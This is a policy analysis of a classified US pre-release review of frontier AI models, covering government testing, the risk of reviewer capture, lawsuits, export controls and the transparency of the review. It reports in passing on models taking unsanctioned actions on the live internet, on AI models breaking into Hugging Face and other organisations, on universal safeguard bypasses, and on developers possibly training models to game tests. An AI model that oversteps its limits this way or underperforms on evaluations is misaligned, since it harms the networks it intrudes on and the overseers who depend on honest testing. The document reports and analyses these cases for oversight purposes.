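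A month earlier, OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements because of the Hugging Face break-in and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. The break-in may therefore have helped stop a later release, although OpenAI has not said so. The government's classified benchmark might not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because it measures cyber capability rather than how a model behaves.

OpenAI could also test the model throughout development and withhold it without having to justify the decision to anyone. Giving up a planned release is expensive, which makes the company's account more credible. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself, so this one decision does not show how often it releases models that an independent tester would have held back.

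### Catches, misses, disputed cases and unknowns

The clearest miss would be a model that government testers cleared of a particular danger and that then caused that kind of harm. No public case clearly fits, partly because the government does not publish what it looked for. The misses in the table are instead harms that no review prevented.

| Result | Case | Who tested, and for how long | What happened | Who says so |
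|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI, before and after launch; hours unknown | Two flaws; attack worked about half the time; repair within one business day | OpenAI; NIST in outline |
| Catch | OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | AISI, May to August | More than a dozen reports, including universal bypasses | OpenAI; AISI in outline |
| Catch | Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | CAISI and AISI, repeatedly; hours unknown | Universal bypasses; Anthropic redesigned the safeguards | Anthropic; both agencies in outline |
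| Catch after release | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI, 122 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet | AISI |
| Catch by the developer | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; duration unknown | OpenAI shelved the release | OpenAI's safety chief, through Reuters |
| Miss, outside any known review | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI; no known government test of IM1 | Mainly a model that OpenAI never meant to release | OpenAI |
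| Miss, possibly before release | Break-ins by three Claude models, from April 2026 | Anthropic and Irregular; government tested safeguards on the model behind Mythos 5 | Intrusions at three organisations, unnoticed until July | Anthropic |
| Disputed | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic; thousands of hours in total | No universal bypass; Amazon found a narrow one after launch; 18-day suspension | Anthropic; officials, mostly anonymous |
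| Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol, June to July 2026 | US government; tests unpublished | Limited release for about 12 days | ABC News; OpenAI |
| Unknown | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic; AISI had no access before release | Fewer harmful actions in the company's simulations | Ticong |
| Unknown | "Several" rejected or withdrawn models | Not stated | No names, dates or reasons | Axios, without a named source |

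## Can the reviewers stay impartial?

Even skilled testers can reach the wrong verdict if something other than the evidence influences them. Capture means that a reviewer comes to put its own interests, or those of the company under review, ahead of the review's purpose. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials may sincerely believe that what helps their agency, or a company they work with every week, also helps the country. Taking a company's advice is not necessarily capture, since the company may be right. The test is whether a reviewer with the same evidence but no stake in the result would have decided differently.

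### An agency that repairs flaws and exploits them

A model that can break into networks is useful to the NSA, but it also threatens the agency if an adversary has it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive as well as defensive uses. Delaying the model's release might protect the public, but it would also give the agency more time with a useful tool before others get it. Self-interest could also make the agency lenient with a developer whose next model it wants.

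The government has long faced the same conflict over software flaws. If the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a web browser, it can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests. The process dates from the Obama administration, but the government first explained it publicly on 15 November 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017).

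The charter released that day, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, makes disclosure the default. The government may keep a flaw secret only if it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Officials can also choose a middle course, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting the government's own use of it.

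The law firm Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* explains that a board with members from many agencies considers the cases. But the NSA runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, so an agency with much to gain from keeping flaws secret also administers the process. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) pointed out that the charter is policy, not law, and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen."

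The best-known example of the harm a secret flaw can do is EternalBlue, an NSA program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers across a network. Former officials said the agency had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only when it feared someone had stolen the program. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers, a group that had been leaking NSA tools since 2016, published EternalBlue. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Henderson (2017), in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, links the charter's publication to that attack.

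The NSA did tell Microsoft about the flaw before the leak, and many of the victims had not installed the patch. Still, the agency got the intelligence while the risk fell mainly on other people, and an agency can easily undervalue a risk like that. Nobody outside the government can judge whether the intelligence was worth it.

The equities process covers only part of the AI problem. Its charter's default should apply to any unknown software flaw that a model finds during review, but the process doesn't cover the model's skill at finding flaws, because a software maker can't repair that. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the equities process, and it gives officials neither a default nor a burden of proof for delaying a model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept secret a flaw that a model found during review.

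### The reviewer as a customer

Three days after signing the order, Trump gave the security agencies another reason to care about new models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed them to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It also required them to revise their purchasing rules within 120 days to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. Delaying public release would also narrow that gap, but the memorandum proposes only faster purchasing.

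Being a customer could also make the NSA a more careful tester, because an agency that plans to run a model on its own networks has good reason to look for hidden faults. The memorandum requires the agencies to test the AI they adopt and make sure it is reliable and they can control it. It also orders the NSA director to submit standard testing methods for national security AI.

However, the government, as a customer, may want different things from a safeguard than the public does. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, but must report each one to the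 president's science and technology adviser. The NSA director must consult the same adviser before designating a covered frontier model. The adviser may therefore give advice on a developer's model while knowing whether the government regards that developer as a difficult supplier.

### What the developers bring to the table

Developers can influence the review because testers depend on them for the model, versions with weaker safeguards and much of the knowledge needed to interpret the results. In a voluntary system, developers can also refuse access, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. Testers who expect to need a company's help again may hesitate to embarrass it.

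The companies also helped write the rules, as the order required. Axios reported that in early May the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight process, and had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the National Cyber Director's office reportedly briefed leading developers again before the order came out.

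BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. The final period is closer to what those officials wanted, but this doesn't show that industry pressure caused the change or that 90 days would have been better. The other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted, which gave a civilian department more say.

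Companies not taking part worry about which firms the rules will favour. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others thought the exemption for open models would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and officials could cause either without meaning to favour anyone.

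A developer could also shape the result by training its models to do well on the test, or to do badly if a high score brought restrictions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could try to "game" benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret helps protect against this, but less so if officials share detailed results with the developers, as the order allows.

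Developers sell to the same government that reviews their models. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The subheadline of Tucker's August 2026 article describes technology giants pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing" while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures. Such contracts give both sides a reason to avoid a public quarrel, but no public document links a contract to a model's review result.

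People have moved between the two sides as well. In April 2024 the Commerce Department put Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. That June, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA until February, to its board. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. All three moves predate the classified review, and none is evidence of favouritism. Specialists are scarce, and a tester who has built frontier models knows where to look for problems. But reviewers may go easy on a future employer or share a former employer's assumptions.

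More people are likely to move between AI companies and government, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to hire technical AI staff faster and to start building a reserve of outside experts who can help when needed. The memorandum includes no guidance for these experts on cases that involve their own employer.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Early access to a covered frontier model is meant for defence, but it may also give a software company a head start on its competitors. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that officials turn down cannot tell whether its case was weak or it lacked connections. Even some investors in the leading developers are uncomfortable with this. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

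According to Quartz (2026), CNBC reported in July that the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse would decide which partners got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC relied on one person familiar with the matter. If that person was right, the clearinghouse had taken on a role that the order does not give it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described a gap between the official position and actual practice.

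The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may also ask partners for sensitive information and a commitment to continued collaboration in return. A partner that depends on early access has reason not to criticise the people who grant it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open politics.

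### Anthropic's lawsuits against the government

The review began while Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was suing the department that runs much of it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. It had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, and its terms already permitted offensive cyber operations. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over fears of sabotage or spying.

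Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for the company in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security.

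The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to *Case*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

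Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A government can reasonably choose another supplier for that reason, but whether Anthropic is a convenient supplier has no bearing on whether the public can safely use its next model.

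According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, all three departments in charge of the review had taken steps against Anthropic. The Treasury and the Department of War had moved to drop the company by early March, and the leadership of Homeland Security had told staff to block its tools. Offices of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls in June, had also removed the tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders. The court suspended the measures at issue in its case on 26 March.

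Neither court considered the June export controls, and the finding of retaliation in February does not prove retaliation in June. Other officials were trying to work with Anthropic all along. Axios reported that the White House was preparing guidance in the spring to let agencies get around the designation and adopt the company's new models. The government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic in August. Even so, a judge with a lawsuit against one of the parties would normally have to step aside, and Section 3 has no such rule for officials.

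Other developers could see what a dispute with the government might cost. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full measures stood, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. In its petition for a rehearing, the company argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer that fears such treatment may accept a delay that the test results do not justify, even if officials never threaten it.

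### The case for a reviewer with a stake

The best reply to these concerns is that the reviewers with the fewest conflicts of interest may also know the least. No other American agency has the NSA's combination of skilled hackers, intelligence on foreign attackers and experience in protecting secret networks. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". But a civilian agency would still need the NSA's expertise, and NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG because it depended on that expertise. Some reformers would therefore separate standard-setting from testing.

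Developers also want the NSA's help, because it is well placed to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. A government that stole a frontier model would get it without safeguards, and few companies can defend themselves against a determined intelligence service. NSPM-11 directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, strengthen data-centre security and help stop rivals from copying a model by training their own on its answers. To do this well, government staff have to know a company's systems in detail.

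Trust also improves testing. The government testers who found serious flaws in 2025 relied on internal material that no law required OpenAI and Anthropic to share. A hostile inspector would probably have received only what the law required, which in the United States was very little. Close contact between reviewers and developers is therefore not in itself a sign of capture.

### What would distinguish capture from cooperation

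Impartial and biased reviews both involve frequent meetings and shared secrets, so officials' decisions are better evidence of whether they are impartial, especially when similar cases involve companies with different relations to the government.

| What to compare | Ordinary cooperation | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Models with similar test results | Similar delays and conditions | Easier terms for favoured companies, or harsher ones for critics |
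| Software flaws that models find during testing | Agencies usually tell the software's makers | The NSA often keeps the most useful ones without an overriding reason |
| Companies' requests to change the rules | Officials accept well-supported requests from large and small companies | Officials mainly accept requests that help the companies in the room |
| Choice of trusted partners | Follows the need to defend important systems | Follows political or commercial ties |
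| Officials with ties to a developer | Step aside from its cases | Take part in deciding them |

The closest available comparison is from June 2026. The administration had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 at nearly the same time as it eased restrictions on Anthropic's models, even though OpenAI was not in court with the Pentagon, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. This is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general and not just about Anthropic.

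But the government treated the two companies differently. Anthropic had to withdraw models already in use, while OpenAI accepted limits before a launch. The bypass of Fable 5 and the reported suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos could explain that difference without bias. The decision to leave rival models alone was also consistent if, as officials said, those models were less capable overall.

Even complete records of which companies had to wait would reveal bias slowly, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose impartial officials would delay half of all borderline models. They would delay three in a row from the same company one time in eight by chance, which is too often for three delays to prove bias against it. Five in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but a company might need years to submit five borderline models. A threshold fixed before a model arrived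 would reveal more, because officials would have to explain even a single case in which they delayed a model that scored below it or approved one that scored above it.

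## Who can check the reviewers?

An outsider would need to see how the reviewers had treated different developers to tell whether they are impartial, and would also need some power over the reviewers to correct them. Most outsiders have either that access or that power, but not both. Congress could have both, but would have to use them largely in secret.

### Congress and the inspectors general

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Their members can read classified material, so secrecy alone is no reason to withhold the NSA's threshold or test results from them. The committees can also hold hearings, issue subpoenas and influence the agency's budget. But it is unclear whether testing a commercial AI model counts as an intelligence activity, and neither committee has said publicly whether it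 has been briefed on the review. A member who learned in a closed session of a mistake in the review could press the agency to correct it, but could not easily tell the public.

Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The office can audit a programme without being named in an order, but it usually waits for a request from Congress.

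At an open hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the June action against Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extremely strong. A committee could compare the two accounts by obtaining CAISI's assessment, which the public has never seen.

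Congress also has some leverage over the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, which depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued in September, these protections were due to expire at the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a senior official who said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress could demand the clearinghouse's rules in return for an extension. It would have less influence over the testing of models, which does not obviously depend on the same protections.

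Inspectors general investigate agencies from the inside and can see classified files. The NSA and the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments each have one. An inspector general could check whether officials kept to the 30 days, whether the test records supported their conclusions, and whether anyone with ties to a developer worked on its case. But none of them covers the whole review. The Office of the National Cyber Director is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them. Their jobs have also been less secure since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. None is publicly known to have examined the AI review.

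### The legal basis of the June letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules would otherwise allow. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

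Lutnick cited two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

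The regulation fits the case poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence services could do with the models.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user receives the model's answers but not its parameters or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and in June 2026 Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export control law. The government could reply that a foreign company can acquire some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. But the export rules let an American company give a finished program to a foreigner in the United States, even though a skilled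 person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore expresses doubt that the risk of copying makes access an export.

The department also skipped a check that applies to ordinary licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The company can apply for a licence, and the export regulations let anyone directly harmed by a BIS decision appeal to the under secretary within 45 days. But Kessler is the under secretary, so to grant an appeal he would have had to overrule his boss, Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

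### How a voluntary request acquires force

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that a developer that ignored the route in the executive order would do so knowing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. Critics had inferred this threat from the timing of the government's actions. Kessler's public answer is much stronger evidence that refusing a request could harm a developer.

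The prospect of an export-control letter could change a developer's answer to a request for delay. Suppose the government asks for 12 days, about as long as OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer thinks refusing would carry a 20% chance of a letter, which would cost it the equivalent of 90 days' sales because some customers would not return. The expected cost of refusing is 0.2 × 90, or 18 days' sales, compared with 12 for waiting. On these invented figures, the developer should wait whenever it puts the chance of a letter above about 13%, even if it is certain that its model is safe.

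A strong legal case would reduce that damage but not prevent it all, because much of it would be done before even a quick court ruling. A California judge suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and the June export controls lasted 18 days.

Companies also have reasons other than fear to comply. In its June announcement, OpenAI called the limited release "the strongest path to broader availability" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, participation can become the expected standard of care, and a company that stays out may damage its reputation.

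### Who could get into court

To have standing in an American court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Anthropic clearly had standing to challenge the June letter, but it negotiated with the government instead. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which allowed it to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

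Legion still wants to know when this could happen again. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in its own lawsuit, Legion said that the government had acted "without notice, without disclosed criteria, and without any process for restoration" when it cut off models that Legion builds with.

The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people most often use to ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary or unexplained agency decision. A plaintiff would instead have to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder to prove than a failure to give good reasons.

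An informal request is even harder to challenge, because there may be no written decision and the executive order creates no enforceable rights. A customer would also have to show that the government caused the delay. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social-media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in the future. Customers would face the same problem if an AI developer said it had chosen to wait.

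### What the First Amendment cases cover

The Supreme Court's main precedent on informal pressure is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask how it had responded, and the distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. It also allowed the publishers to sue, although the commission had written only to distributors.

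An AI developer could cite the case to challenge a request backed by a hint of export controls, and Kessler's remark would be useful evidence. If officials pressed a cloud company to stop offering a model, the model's developer could probably sue too.

In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association said that New York's financial regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade companies, but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone's views. An appeals court later found the regulator immune from damages, so a plaintiff can get no money even after winning on the constitutional principle.

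Vullo would apply directly if officials delayed a model because its developer had criticised them. But if they delayed it because it could break into banks, the developer would first have to show that releasing a model is a form of speech, which courts have not settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The government's most useful precedent is United States v. The Progressive (1979). A federal judge barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ban. If a model could explain how to build a weapon, officials might cite this case against it. But the judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts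 information about nuclear weapons and lets the government seek an injunction. No comparable statute covers frontier models. Even with the Act, the government had to persuade a judge before it could block the article.

Bernstein v. Department of Justice is closer to the June letter because it concerned export controls. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student. In 1999 an appeals panel held that source code is speech when programmers use it to exchange ideas. It found the export licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no prompt review by a court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

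The reasoning also fits a frontier model less well, because nobody can read its parameters as a programmer reads source code. The best argument for a closed model's developer under the export rules is that customers never receive the technology, but this makes it harder to claim that the government stopped the developer from publishing code. The developer would have to argue instead that the model's answers are speech, as Legion did when it called them "informational materials". An open model's developer could more easily compare itself to Bernstein, because it publishes the parameters.

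### Freedom-of-information requests and the press

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records and sue if it refuses. A judge can read the disputed records in private and order their release, though courts often defer to officials on national security. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none of their 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal, which includes a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and 28 messages to developers identifying the trusted partners that could receive a covered model early.

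The earliest message on the list dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had final rules. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose some of their customers and officials choose among them. In July a White House official denied giving approvals for AI releases, according to a CNBC story reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials approve a model's first users but not its release.

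In August, a White House official described the framework as unclassified, but one of the exemptions the government now cites in refusing to release it covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified all or part of the document later. The rules allow this even after someone has requested the document, if a senior official takes part in the decision. When asked for the framework's legal authority, the government identified only a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

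Even a successful FOIA request may take too long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025. Protect Democracy argues that facts about the review become outdated within weeks, as one model replaces another.

Journalists have revealed more. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after its date, and lawyers could only have guessed at its legal basis without the text. But reporters depend on what sources choose to leak, and they cannot force officials to disclose the rest. For example, nobody has yet been able to check the report that "several" models were rejected.

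### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The Wall Street Journal first reported the restrictions on CAISI on 9 June, in Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Citing unnamed sources, the Journal said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, including some officials' complaints that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally.

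Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House that month. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter. Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help other researchers and had made businesses aware of flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI continued to publish for a while. It posted an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July, and later that month a joint report with Britain's AISI on Kimi K3. Both models came from foreign companies, so the pause may at first have applied mainly to American models. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited a report that CAISI's assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

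CAISI has also lost much of its independence. Its head, Collin Burns, held the job for four days in April, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. This civilian unit once published its own findings, but it can no longer serve as a public check on the classified review.

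### The dispute over British testing

AISI can provide a second opinion because it has its own staff and tests, and it has published findings that embarrassed developers. But it depends on companies for early access to their models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request may explain why Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

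A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That may be true, but AISI was able to test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. There is a reasonable case for letting a model's home government test it first, especially if the model can attack that government's networks. But developers work to launch dates, so if the American review uses up the available time, AISI can test the model only after release.

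The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can therefore share models with AISI again without displeasing the White House, but they are not required to. The episode shows how easily one government can weaken an outside check that depends on voluntary access.

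### What developers can disclose

Of all outsiders, developers know the most about the reviews of their own models. Anthropic made the June suspension public within hours and later published its case against the decision. It had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". But a company in a dispute will publish the evidence that helps it, and one that hopes for quick approval of its next model may publish nothing. Developers also cannot see how officials treated their competitors.

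Information mostly flows from developers to the government. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. No known rule requires the government to tell the public when it delays a model's release.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy protects some real interests. Hickok, who criticises the order, acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder to game, since a developer that knew the threshold could stop just below it. Publishing a description of an unrepaired flaw would directly help attackers, and spies could even use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to steal from.

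These arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the content of the tests than for the rules of the review. An attacker would learn little about hacking from the legal authority for a request or the procedure for disputing one. The government has published comparable information, including yearly counts of secrecy orders on inventions and the charter for deciding which software flaws to keep secret.

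CAISI's July reports show that officials can also publish some test results safely. CAISI and AISI described Kimi K3's cyber capabilities before the planned release of the model's parameters. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, so readers learned something about an American model without seeing any test questions. Officials may have been more willing to publish because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are Chinese, but the danger of helping attackers does not depend on where a model comes from.

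The table applies the same reasoning to the main facts that are missing.

| Fact | What the public would learn | Main danger | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority, procedures and conflict-of-interest rules | What developers agree to and how they can object | Very little | Now |
| Numbers of models reviewed, delayed and rejected | Whether "several" means three or thirty | Readers might identify a model | Yearly |
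| Length of each review | Whether officials keep to 30 days | Hints about an unannounced model | After release |
| Broad category of concern | Whether reviews go beyond hacking | Attackers might look for the same weakness | After repair, or in yearly totals |
| Outcome for a named model | Whether officials treat similar cases alike | Harm to the developer's business | After release |
| Exact threshold | Whether officials apply one standard to everyone | Developers could aim just below it | Only if that danger is small |
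| Test questions and unrepaired flaws | How good the tests are | Direct help to attackers and cheating developers | Not while in use |

Published counts need the most care because there are so few frontier developers. If the government reported one rejection in a month when only one company postponed a launch, readers could tell which model was rejected. Yearly totals would hide the model's identity better, though perhaps not from competitors. A model that never reaches the market is harder to keep anonymous, and officials might have to omit the category of concern when only one model falls into it.

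## What would a formal evaluation need to add?

If the government published the rules of its review, outsiders could follow what officials do, but the review would still be voluntary, short and centred on hacking. A formal evaluation would need duties and powers that Executive Order 14409 leaves out. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed several versions of such an evaluation since the summer of 2026. Parts of it already exist in state laws and in developers' agreements with outside evaluators.

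### Eight missing functions

| Function | Weakness it would repair | Case that shows the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit models | Developers can refuse, and officials resort to hints about export controls | AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before release |
| Scope beyond cyber | The benchmark omits biological weapons and a model's conduct | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct |
| Deep and early access | Testers get at most 30 days, near the end of development | A model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into Hugging Face |
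| Separate bodies to set and apply the standard | The NSA director controls both | NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG on the NSA's word |
| Written reasons, deadlines and appeal | A developer cannot answer a concern that nobody has explained | The June letter to Anthropic gave no details |
| Repeat testing after updates | A model can cross the threshold after passing | AISI's test models did far longer tasks with a larger token budget |
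| Follow-up after release | Users find what testers missed | Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards within days |
| Record of misses and false alarms | Nobody can estimate the review's error rates | Nobody can check the "several" reported rejections |

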